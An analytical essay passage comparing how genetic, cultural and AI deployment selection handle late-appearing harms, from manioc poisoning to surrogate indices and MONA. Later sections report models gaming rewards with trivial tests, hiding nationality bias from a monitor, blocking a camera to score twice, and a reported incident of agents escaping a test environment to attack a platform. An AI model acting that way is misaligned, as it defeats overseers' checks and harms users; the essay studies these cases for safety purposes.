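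The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses manioc to argue that inherited customs often contain knowledge that no individual has. University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces much of the relevant chapter from his book *The Secret of Our Success*. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash manioc roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. This work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

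Henrich imagines a mother who tries to save time when preparing bitter manioc. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so she could reasonably conclude that the other steps are unnecessary. If she skipped them, her family would begin to show signs of chronic poisoning years later. Henrich calls the procedure causally opaque because a person who follows it cannot easily tell what each step is for. He thinks people keep it because they copy healthy and successful members of their community and trust what they inherit. He reports no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning in societies in the Americas that have relied on bitter manioc for thousands of years.

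Bitterness is a proxy for poison, and boiling affects the two differently. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, a European food-safety review, finds that boiling or baking fresh manioc roots usually leaves half or more of the cyanide. In *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, Fogarty and Hoyle (2026) use manioc to illustrate how a procedure could develop one step at a time. In their example, peeling removes 50% of the cyanide, soaking for a day removes 31% of what is left, and boiling for 25 minutes removes 45% of the remainder. Grating alone removes none, but it raises the share that soaking removes from 31% to 41%.

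All four steps together would remove about 84% of the cyanide. The Tukanoans' toxic varieties average at least 310 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram of fresh root, so about 50 milligrams would remain. That is five times the international safety limit for a kilogram of flour, and a kilogram of flour takes more than a kilogram of root to make. A safe procedure therefore needs longer soaking, fermentation or drying. Fogarty and Hoyle treat every reduction in cyanide as an improvement that a population can find and keep, but a cook who judges by taste and immediate sickness seems likely to stop noticing improvements much sooner.

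### What happened in Africa

According to *Introduction and diffusion of cassava in Africa* (Carter, Fresco and colleagues, 1997), Portuguese traders brought manioc (cassava) to the African coast before 1600, and Africans then spread it inland over two or three centuries. Henrich argues that the crop arrived without the Amazonian methods of processing it or the habit of following them strictly, and that chronic poisoning was still a serious problem hundreds of years later.

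The history seems more mixed than that. Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and Jackson (2022), in *Improving Safety of Cassava Products*, write that rural Africans "soon learned" to remove the poison by drying and fermenting the roots. Some West Africans may already have known how to treat toxic yams. Slave ships also carried some processing methods across the Atlantic, and Africans adapted them. One was the method for making gari, a coarse cassava meal.

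*Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, by Banea, Poulter and Rosling, shows how people can lose a safe method. The study compared villages in two regions of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 1989. In Bandundu, families had traditionally soaked cassava roots for four or five nights. In 1975, a new highway allowed traders to reach the area by lorry. They wanted firmer roots that would not break up on the way to the capital, so they asked for shorter soaking. Women who needed money then shortened the soaking further, often to one or two nights.

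The affected villages suffered outbreaks of konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently paralyses both legs. In the other region, Bas-Zaire, women soaked the roots for at least four nights. The researchers found no shortcuts there, and there were no reports of outbreaks.

In Bandundu, the women knew that short soaking could make people sick within hours. Their families still often ate short-soaked roots meant for sale during the dry season, when food was scarce. They took a known risk because they were poor, unlike the mother in Henrich's example, who sees no danger. In individual interviews, 47 of 50 women said they soaked their own family's roots for three nights, but the researchers learned from group discussions and observation that many did not always do so. An earlier study of konzo in the same region had found no link with poorly processed roots, possibly because people were unwilling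 to talk about it.

But the study also supports Henrich's point that the process is hard to understand. The researchers asked two local women to prepare flour by three shortcut methods, then measured the cyanide in it.

| Shortcut | Soaking | Cyanide in the flour (mg per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dried roots | 1 night | 115 |
| Small dried pieces | 1 night | 26 |
| Small dried pieces | 2 nights | 185 |

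Small pieces contained seven times as much cyanide when they were soaked for an extra night. The softer roots dried faster after the women pounded them, and the reaction that breaks down the poison stopped when the pieces became too dry. A cook relying on common sense would probably have chosen the worst method.

Some of the harm is much less visible than konzo. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that children in affected areas of the Democratic Republic of the Congo show impaired thinking even when they do not have konzo. If most children in a village are affected, parents have no healthy group nearby to compare them with.

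Diet and instability also influence who falls ill. *Chronic poisoning by hydrogen cyanide in cassava and its prevention* notes that a lack of protein makes the body less able to get rid of cyanide. *Detoxifying cassava* (2010) summarises work by researchers who think that careful processing and a reasonable diet normally prevent konzo, and that outbreaks occur mainly when social and economic stability breaks down. Drought raises the cyanide in the plant, and the hunger it causes encourages people to take shortcuts in processing. Comparing Africa with the Amazon therefore does not isolate the effect of inherited knowledge.

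### Does manioc processing depend on blind copying?

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin argue that Tukanoan women have good reasons for each step. The early, laborious steps remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The last step takes two days but hardly any effort. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose research Henrich relied on, whether this step affected the taste. She replied that it gave the bread a sourer flavour and a better texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman made her bread.

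This seriously weakens the claim that the practice survives only through faith in tradition. Mercier and Morin concede that the preference might itself result from copying, since people tend to like the food they grew up with. They suggest giving the bread to people from several cultures to see whether they also prefer it.

Henrich does not seem to have published a direct reply to the point about taste, but his chapter offers a partial one. He argues that people can learn to enjoy things they naturally dislike, such as chilli peppers, by copying those they admire. If communities that liked sour bread stayed healthier, and others copied them, cultural selection could have produced the taste as well as the technique. The taste test would be needed to support this explanation, and even a learned preference might have spread for reasons unrelated to health.

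The staple food in Bas-Zaire was chikwangue, a steamed paste that cooks can make only from soft, well-soaked roots. A family that shortened the soaking would have ruined the meal. The porridge that people ate in Bandundu could be made from poorly soaked roots, so a shorter soak did not spoil the food there. In both Bas-Zaire and the Amazon, people had an immediate reason to keep a practice whose main health benefit came later. If this explanation is right, a safe custom may last because it also happens to make better food, and it becomes vulnerable when the recipe or the market changes.

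The forum post *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures* raises other doubts, though its writer had read only a review of Henrich's book. It argues that people could have discovered the danger from acute poisoning and developed the methods by deliberate experiment. This is plausible for the early steps, but they could not have judged from acute symptoms when the remaining cyanide was low enough to be safe over a lifetime of meals.

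The post also suggests that Amazonian peoples may have evolved a greater resistance to cyanide, which its writer calls pure conjecture. Selection would have had to be strong to do this in four thousand years, or about 160 human generations. A 1% advantage would raise a variant's odds only fivefold in that time. A 5% advantage could take the variant from 1% to about 96% of the population, but the poison would have to substantially reduce the number of children born to people without it, and harm that came mainly in old age would not do that.

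### What each process can remove

Genetic selection can remove a harm without anybody noticing it or understanding its cause. The harm only has to reduce the number of surviving offspring or other close relatives by enough to outweigh any early benefit and the effects of chance. Selection cannot remove a harm that begins after people have stopped having or helping children. Williams expected long lives after the last birth to be rare in wild populations, which would mean that few wild animals experience such harms. Many people, however, now live for decades at ages when selection on their genes is weakest.

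Cultural selection has different limits from genetic selection because a custom can spread even if its followers die childless, as long as others copy them first. Culture can also respond to harms that come too late in life for genetic selection to act on, since someone who falls ill at 70 can still warn younger people. This response can be quick. The Fore gave up a central funeral custom within about a decade, and Bandundu abandoned its old soaking rule in less time than a child takes to grow up.

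Finding the cause of a late harm is therefore a bigger obstacle for culture than speed. Copying can remove a harmful practice if enough of its long-term followers are visibly worse off than their neighbours. It works poorly if the practice is spreading fast or if everybody already follows it, so a custom that leaves every child in a village slightly impaired can last indefinitely. The University of Notre Dame's commentary adds that a custom's survival does not make it better in any other way people care about.

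People can get past these limits by deliberately testing parts of a practice and sharing the results, which Fogarty and Hoyle regard as an important difference from genetic evolution. But the test has to measure something that predicts the harm. A cook in Bandundu who tasted the flour would have learned little about the risk of konzo. Banea and colleagues measured the cyanide, so they could tell which of the three shortcuts left the most poison without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

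## How selection in deployment differs from genetic and cultural selection

A store can put last month's chatbot back into service, which no species can do with its genes. It can also give a new chatbot to every customer overnight, while a custom may take decades to spread between households. Some of these differences shorten the correction lag and others lengthen it.

| | Genetic selection | Cultural selection | Deployment-time selection |
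|---|---|---|---|
| What passes on | Genes | Skills, customs, beliefs | Weights, prompts, notes, training data, reward signals |
| Where variation comes from | Random mutation and recombination | Mistakes, experiments, borrowing | Random differences between answers, and designers' changes |
| Time per generation | About 25 years in humans | Days to decades | Hours for a prompt, months for a model |
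| Who selects | Nobody; survival and breeding decide | The people who copy | Users, developers, business customers |
| Does the selector bear the harm? | No selector; carriers and their relatives bear it | Usually, because copiers follow the custom themselves | Users often do; developers only through lost sales, lawsuits or fines |
| Can old versions come back? | Not once a variant has died out | Only if somebody remembers them | Within about a day, if the developer hosts the model and kept the old one |
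| Can anyone act on a prediction? | No | Yes, but people often don't know the cause | Yes, and testers can try a behaviour on simulated users |

An AI system's behaviour can last without the system having offspring. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's large language models as a case of "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update the same system, and each version keeps changes that came from the use of earlier ones. Rainey compares this with Lamarckian inheritance, the discredited idea that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives, such as a giraffe's stretched neck. A chatbot that picks up a habit from one month's ratings can pass it to the next month's version. Both harmful habits and corrections can therefore enter a whole line of models in one step.

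### What shortens the correction lag

After the evidence begins to count, the overstatement in the growth model takes another 52 weeks to fall from 65% of answers to 1%. A rollback could remove it in about a day, as one did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. People can also return to an old custom, but each household has to be persuaded separately.

Chat logs are also better evidence than memory. OpenAI could count the word "goblin" in past outputs, whereas women interviewed for a study of cassava in Zaire overstated how long they soaked the roots. However, an operator that deletes its logs after a year can't match them with a harm that takes two years to appear.

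Developers can redesign a behaviour without waiting for better variants to win. The Price equation, a general description of how traits change, separates the two processes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relies on it because it applies to anything that passes on traits, with or without genes. In one common form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here *z* is how often a version of the chatbot overstates, *w* is the number of new chatbots that people build from it, Δz is the change in *z* from a version to its copies, and a bar means an average. Suppose one chatbot overstates in 30% of its answers and another in 10%, and shops build three new chatbots from the first and one from the second. If the copies are exact, the average rises from 20% to 25%, and this five-point rise is the covariance term. If a developer edits every copy to overstate ten percentage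 points less often, the last term is −10 points and the average falls to 15%.

One deliberate edit has more than reversed the effect of selection. Mutation also contributes to the last term in biology, but mutations occur regardless of whether they would help. A harm that takes two years to appear affects neither term before then, unless somebody predicts it and edits the copies.

Prediction matters most when harm latency is long, because a process that reacts only to results cannot correct a behaviour until the harm appears. Its correction lag is at least as long as the latency, even with strong selection and good records. A developer who acts on a forecast can correct the behaviour before the first harm appears.

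### What lengthens it

One model can serve millions of people at once. In the earlier example of a time-saving way to prepare food, only 27 households use it when the first one falls ill, and the method would take about 63 years to reach a million households. OpenAI's flattering update reached its users in two days. If an update reaches 100 million people and later harms one in 10,000 of them, 10,000 people may already be on course for the harm by the end of the first week.

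When the harm appears, 10,000 cases in the same few weeks are easier to detect than a smaller number would be. But if everyone received the update, there is no similar group without it to compare them with, whereas a custom that spreads slowly leaves many such groups for most of its history.

The people who select AI systems also tend to be better protected from the harm. A parent who skips a step in preparing food usually eats the same meal as the children. A manager who chooses the more confident chatbot because it sells more televisions doesn't use the televisions that customers buy, and may have changed jobs before a slower harm appears. Users bear the harm, but they give their ratings before they know about it.

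### Faster generations do not bring the harm forward

Hendrycks expects evolution among AI systems to be extremely fast, because its speed depends on the number of generations and not on how long they take. This reasonably explains how quickly a behaviour could spread, but it doesn't apply to harm latency, which is a length of time in people's lives.

If a behaviour takes two years to cause harm and the developer releases a new model every three months, it will have released eight more models by the time the first harm appears.

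| What changes | Time per round | Harm latency | Rounds before the first harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genes | 25 years | 40 years | 1.6 |
| The time-saving custom | 5 years | 15 years | 3 |
| Models | 3 months | 2 years | 8 |
| Versions in product tests | 2 weeks | 2 years | 52 |
| Prompts | 1 day | 2 years | 730 |

In one of Hendrycks's speculative scenarios, AI systems modify themselves up to thousands of times an hour. At a thousand modifications an hour, a system would make about 17.5 million before the first harm.

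Species that breed quickly also tend to suffer a gene's harms early, because the harm happens to the body that carries the gene. A fruit fly can breed within about two weeks and is old within a few months. The harm from an AI system, by contrast, happens to people, whose savings, health and friendships don't change any faster when the developer releases models more often.

More frequent releases can even make matters worse. Suppose that a behaviour starts at a share of 1% and that each release raises its odds by 50%. With one release a year, its share is about 2% when the first harm appears. With a release every three months it is 21%, and with one every month it is 99%. (Monthly releases might each change the behaviour less, in which case the share need not be higher. The first harm would still take two years.)

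Frequent releases help once the developer knows the cause, because it can then correct the behaviour in the next release, which is at most three months away on a quarterly schedule and at most a year away on an annual one. The longest possible correction lag is 27 months with quarterly releases and 36 with annual ones, so releasing four times as often shortens it by a quarter. Without a prediction, no release schedule could bring it below 24 months, because the developer can take that long to learn the cause.

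Rapid succession also makes the evidence harder to use. If a developer releases a new version every quarter, a customer harmed after two years may have used nine versions of the chatbot. Even if somebody traces the harm to the original version, the developer can answer that it retired that version 21 months ago and that nobody has shown the same fault in the current one. Showing the fault from outcomes would take another two years, and eight more releases would follow in that time. Meanwhile, rolling back to a version without the behaviour would undo two years of improvements. A quarterly pace is realistic, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in about half a year.

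### Which kind of selection AI undergoes

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems evolve like wild animals or like farm animals. Most of the dispute is about whether AI will come to seek power, but the positions also have implications for late harms.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection already applies to AI systems. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because companies build different models, reuse what works and imitate successful rivals. Competition among companies and armed forces favours systems that spread in ways that harm people. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, referring to the effect of their behaviour, not to any intention.

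He argues that a product can spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful, and he expects selection to favour systems that are useful in the short run even if they harm people later. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, describes a "survival of the most addictive" dynamic.

Hendrycks also expects companies to stop checking an AI system's decisions after months or years in which nothing needed correcting. If a behaviour takes two years to cause harm, a company would see nothing to correct during that time and could stop checking shortly before the harm begins. By then, other parts of the business might depend on the system, and Hendrycks lists such dependence as another trait that helps a system survive.

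His argument relies largely on general reasoning and invented scenarios, and the inference from successful spreading to selfishness is open to question. The conclusion about late harms doesn't depend on that inference, because it follows whenever people choose systems by their early results.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but object that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs also meet them, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what survives.

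Boudry and Friederich propose domestication as a better comparison. Their test is whether people control reproduction, a criterion already in use in the second half of the nineteenth century, according to *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*. By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to build and release rather than leaving them to compete and reproduce in the wild. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision, or "went feral", could evolve dangerous drives.

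They also doubt that competition necessarily makes products less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

The comparison with airlines is less reassuring for late harms. A crash is visible within hours, and everybody knows which airline was involved, so passengers can consider it when they next buy a ticket. *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry's (2025) summary for general readers, gives the similar example of companies hurrying to update a chatbot that does something obviously dangerous, such as encouraging suicide. Companies have no such reason to hurry when a chatbot gives pleasant advice that turns out badly two years later.

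### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", by which they mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. In their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They argue that recent developments are pushing AI towards open-ended evolution.

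The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version of it and tests the result. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce successors. He seems to be right, but human control over the tests doesn't ensure that they detect delayed faults. An agent whose programs contain a fault that surfaces after a year of use can score as well as one whose programs are sound.

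An ecosystem scenario would mainly lengthen the removal stage. The blind period could stay the same, but afterwards nobody could roll back every copy or search a central log. Incomplete removal would also favour the copies that are hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If a clean-up deleted 99% of the copies and the rest doubled every week, the population would return to its original size in less than seven weeks.

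Many real cases fall between the two scenarios. As Boudry reports, Müller and colleagues point out that anyone can copy and modify openly released models and agent templates, so hobbyists, users and competitors all influence what spreads. A company may select for docility, and a platform may then select for engagement. Boudry replies that thousands of people also bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan, and that selectors with different aims are less likely to converge on one dangerous type.

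That reply is somewhat persuasive against the fear that AI systems will all become power-hungry. It is much less persuasive about late harms, because selectors with different aims can still miss the same harms. A hobbyist who wants a funny chatbot and a bank that wants a polite one will both choose within days or weeks, so neither will see a harm that takes two years to appear.

Boudry concedes that human selection can produce harmful products, such as cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. He attributes the harm to the companies' pursuit of profit and not to blind evolution, a distinction that matters for deciding whom to regulate. But the example is also a reason not to assume that domestication prevents late harms, because people controlled every step of the design and cigarettes still killed many of their users decades later.

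In a shorter version of his case, published as a PNAS commentary in July 2026, Boudry argued that the original paper had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous form of evolution. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answered that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. The same limitation applies to late harms, because the observed behaviour may look good for months.

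The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. A commenter on Boudry's next essay mentioned the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This was a serious loss of control over what the agents did, but OpenAI still decided which models to train and release, so it kept control over reproduction in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

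In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that judging AI by its surface features is probably unavoidable and carries some risk. He also claims that a deployed language model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with training on user feedback, in which the shopping chatbot's false claim becomes more common because customers believe it. The model as a whole may have no stake in the result, as Boudry argues, but the behaviour still spreads.

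Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For late harms, one candidate is the number of selection rounds in one harm latency, which a regulator could estimate in either scenario.

### What breeders can see in time

Boudry answers the worry about surface features mainly by pointing out that breeders selected on them for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But breeders could remove only the faults they noticed in time. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and most of their own examples are faults that people could notice in time. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least prevent it from breeding. Breeding has sometimes made potatoes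 poisonous, which people can discover soon after eating them.

A fault that appears late in life is much harder to breed out. In an invented example, a dog carries one copy of a gene that causes a nerve disease at age eight. Each dog has puppies at age two, and the breeder keeps four of them for breeding. By the time the first dog falls ill, it has 340 descendants in four generations. Each puppy of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, so about 30 of the descendants carry it, but all 340 look healthy.

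With a complete pedigree, the breeder could stop breeding from the whole family, though this would also exclude about 310 dogs without the gene. Natural selection couldn't do this, because a great-grandparent's illness doesn't stop a healthy animal from breeding. Without a pedigree, the breeder might not realise the cases are connected when the descendants begin to fall ill.

Controlled breeding can also weaken selection against late harm. In the earlier example of an animal that breeds from age two to age ten, a death at six reduced its reproduction 32% as much as a death before breeding. If a farmer stops breeding each animal after age five, a death at six doesn't affect its reproduction. Similarly, when a developer replaces each model after three months, the model has already passed on its behaviour by the time any later harm appears, and only a deliberate decision can change that.

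The domestication argument is therefore fairly convincing for aggression and other faults that developers can see and want to remove. For late harms, its strength depends on how well developers can predict them. Boudry and Friederich don't claim otherwise, and they warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

Another of their examples is nuclear power, which has become safer. One measure of its progress is theoretical core damage frequency, an estimate of how often a reactor of a given design would suffer core damage. Engineers can calculate this because they know the main ways a reactor fails, and a regulator can use the estimate to reject a design before it has had an accident. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI systems are much more opaque and can fail in far more ways, so a developer has much less information for predicting a late harm.

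## Ways to shorten the delay, and their limits

In the 78-week illustration, a behaviour spread for 26 weeks before evidence counted against it, and harm latency accounted for 20 of those weeks. Even if the developer noticed the harm, traced it and decided to act on the day it first appeared, the blind period would still last 20 weeks and the correction lag 60 weeks. The developer would need something that predicts the harm to act before that day, and a faster way to remove the behaviour to finish sooner.

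### Early indicators of a late outcome

Cancer researchers often cannot wait to learn whether a drug prolongs life, so they measure whether it shrinks tumours as a surrogate, or stand-in. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show how to combine several surrogates into one forecast.

Their method uses two sets of data. One is a recent experiment, which records who received which version of a product and what happened to them early on. The other is a set of older records with the same early results and the eventual outcome. From the older records, the developer estimates

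μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here *Y* is the late outcome, *S* is the set of early indicators, and *X* is what was known about the person beforehand. The developer then calculates this prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone in the experiment and compares the two groups' averages.

An invented example shows how the index can reverse a decision. Suppose that in the television store's old records, each extra point in the end-of-chat rating went with a 2-percentage-point higher chance that the customer still shopped there two years later, and each call to the help line in the first month went with a 4-percentage-point lower chance. A confident chatbot raises the average rating by 0.5 points and adds an average of 0.4 first-month calls per customer. The index predicts that the share of customers still shopping there after two years will change by 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 4, or −0.6 percentage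 points. The ratings alone would have predicted a gain of 1 percentage point.

The forecast is right only if three strong assumptions hold. People must receive the versions at random, or as good as at random, which a product test ensures. The same early results must lead to the same late outcomes in the experiment as in the old records (comparability). And the version must affect the late outcome only through the measured indicators (surrogacy). If the confident chatbot also sells warranties that customers regret in the second year, and no early indicator reflects this, the index will miss it. Athey and colleagues point out that the two sets of data cannot reveal such a failure, because neither contains both the version and the late outcome.

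They tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the late 1980s that had chosen its participants at random. In Riverside county, nine years of records covered 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 outside it. They set aside Riverside's late results and built the index from 13,725 people in three other places.

| Estimate of the programme's effect on employment | Percentage points |
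|---|---|
| Measured over all nine years | 6.4 |
| Index from the first three months | 1.1 |
| Index from the first 18 months | 6.1 |
| Effect during the first 18 months, without an index | 11.7 |

An estimate from the first 18 months of data came close to the programme's average effect over nine years. The simple estimate was almost double the true figure because the effect faded. The task was made a little easier by the fact that those 18 months are a sixth of the nine years being averaged.

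The researchers could also use the complete records to check their assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable once the index covered about 15 months. Comparability failed a statistical test, but the discrepancy was small. If they had not assumed surrogacy, the 18-month data would have been consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 percentage points, so the forecast's precision comes largely from that assumption.

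Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of indices that have worked in several past experiments. For AI systems, such a library could cover only harms that someone has already waited long enough to observe. For example, no old records link the wording of a chat to a poor pension 20 years later.

### How selection can break an indicator

An indicator that predicted well in the past can fail once somebody tries to raise it. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on adverts. If past adverts were informative, the people who clicked were often interested in buying, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait advert attracts clicks from people who aren't interested in buying. Measuring time on the seller's website as well would probably reduce the error, because it is harder to raise both measures than one without attracting interested buyers.

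*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes a similar problem. One participant imagined a company that finds a link between use after seven days and use after 60, then sends all users a notification every seven days. Use on the seventh day rises, but the notification has broken its link with use after 60 days. In a real test, Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately gave some users worse results. Those users put more effort into refining their searches, which could easily be mistaken for engagement, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

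Hidden causes can mislead even an honest developer. People with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year, so past records exaggerate how much increasing use now would raise use later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. Statisticians are working on corrections, including one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), but these need further assumptions.

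An indicator would probably be less reliable as a training reward than in a product test. If the store rewarded its chatbot for reducing calls to the help line, the chatbot might learn to tell customers that the line is always busy. Calls would fall and the index would rise, but the customers would still leave. An index seems safer as a check before release, though a developer who picks the version with the highest index out of a thousand will tend to pick one whose index is too high.

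Early results work well for ordinary business decisions. Most of the workshop's participants thought effects rarely change from good to bad over time. Sigerson and colleagues report that in 200 product tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the benefit of running more tests outweighs the greater reliability of long ones. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index based on one month of data gave about the same estimate as 18 months of actual revenue. But choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on what the company already did.

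These results are less reassuring about late harms, because two months is short and all the outcomes were measures of use or revenue, which can stay high while a product harms its users. The workshop also agreed that reversals are more common in changes to content quality, games that press players to spend, and some pricing tests. In the first two, a product can gain attention or money immediately by giving people something worse, much as the shopping chatbot does.

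When harmful changes are rare, most of an indicator's alarms can also be false. Suppose one change in 100 causes a late harm, and an indicator catches 80% of the harmful changes but flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag about six harmless changes for every harmful one. A developer who has seen several false alarms will probably want more evidence before acting on the next, which lengthens the decision stage again.

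### Comparison groups that last for years

A developer can avoid forecasting by keeping a random group of users on the old version for as long as the harm takes to appear. The harm still takes just as long to appear, but the developer can identify its cause sooner. If the two groups differ after two years, the developer knows the change caused the difference.

According to Sigerson and colleagues, Facebook used this method to study its feed ranking by removing several quality rules, including rules against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, so a test that short would have counted against the change, but within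 three months watch time had risen above that of the comparison group.

Few companies run tests of this length. Tests usually last three days to three months, and workshop participants could identify only about seven platforms that had tested a single feature for longer. During a long test, the company has to maintain the old version, and users of that version miss any improvements. Companies also tend to stop a test early when the effect is obviously large, so the tests that do run long are a skewed sample. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the evidence that reversals are rare.

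For AI systems, the greater difficulty is that the product changes during the test. If a developer releases a new model every three months and a harm takes two years to appear, comparing other users with a group kept on the original model could show only that something in the last eight releases did harm. To find out which release was responsible, the developer would need a separate group for each one. Eight groups of 235,000 users, the size calculated earlier for a rare harm, would take about 1.9 million people, and the developer would have to keep eight old models running.

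A long test is still useful after the thing it tested is obsolete, because it shows whether an early indicator predicted the outcome. Developers could then detect the next behaviour of the same kind sooner. The workshop concluded that even a few such tests are very valuable, and that nothing replaces them. But an indicator that works for one kind of change can mislead for another, so a developer who has learned to predict the late effects of notifications still knows little about those of flattery.

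### Approval based on predicted consequences

Sometimes a person can foresee a harm by looking at what the system is about to do. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train on that judgement. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for the rewards that come later in the episode. Under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a step earns only

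r_MONA = r_immediate + r_approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Later events don't change the step's credit, so training encourages only long-term plans that look good to the overseer. The method is meant to prevent plans in which an early step helps a later one get an undeserved reward.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned a reward for passing those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs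 were better.

In the second setting, a loan office, the model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more harshly for some nationalities and to use that tone in its decisions, which the monitor almost never caught. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

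The third was a simple game in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box, pushed both boxes in and scored twice, but the MONA agent did not do this.

MONA lowered the measured reward in both experiments with language models. In the programming case, the developer lost nothing of value, because the extra reward came from weak tests. In the loan case, the model became less accurate, but only by losing accuracy that the rules forbade. In other tasks, MONA would also rule out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players until after the game. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring and patching were enough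 for the time being.

MONA alone would not correct the shopping chatbot, because the false 8K claim earns its reward in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method cannot solve sycophancy. The claim would stop earning reward only if the person giving approval had the specification sheet, and the correction would then come mostly from the sheet rather than from MONA.

They also disagree with the case for hindsight feedback. In a further loan experiment, they based approval on how the application turned out when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The hidden hints about nationality came back, because the rewriting step could now earn approval by influencing the copy. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks good in advance. The opposite problem arose in Liang and colleagues' shop, where the chatbot could manipulate what the customer expected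 but not what was delivered. The better kind of feedback therefore seems to depend on whether the system can more easily corrupt the forecast or the outcome. If a harm is two years away, a developer that wants to act early can use only the forecast.

In the box game, even quite inaccurate approval worked if the researchers chose a suitable planning horizon. But they made the approval inaccurate by adding random noise. An overseer who has never thought of a particular late harm makes the same mistake every time, so more training on that overseer's approval will not average it out. Because later outcomes never enter the training signal, the mistake lasts until the overseer learns of the harm some other way.

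### Staged release, rollback and filtering

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This limits the number of people exposed during the blind period if the first stage lasts longer than the harm latency. If the store kept its chatbot to 5% of customers for all 26 weeks and then withdrew it, exposure would be one twentieth of that under a full release. The store would need about 4.7 million customers for that 5% to contain the 235,000 people in the earlier example. A rival that released its chatbot to all customers immediately would also have half a year's head start.

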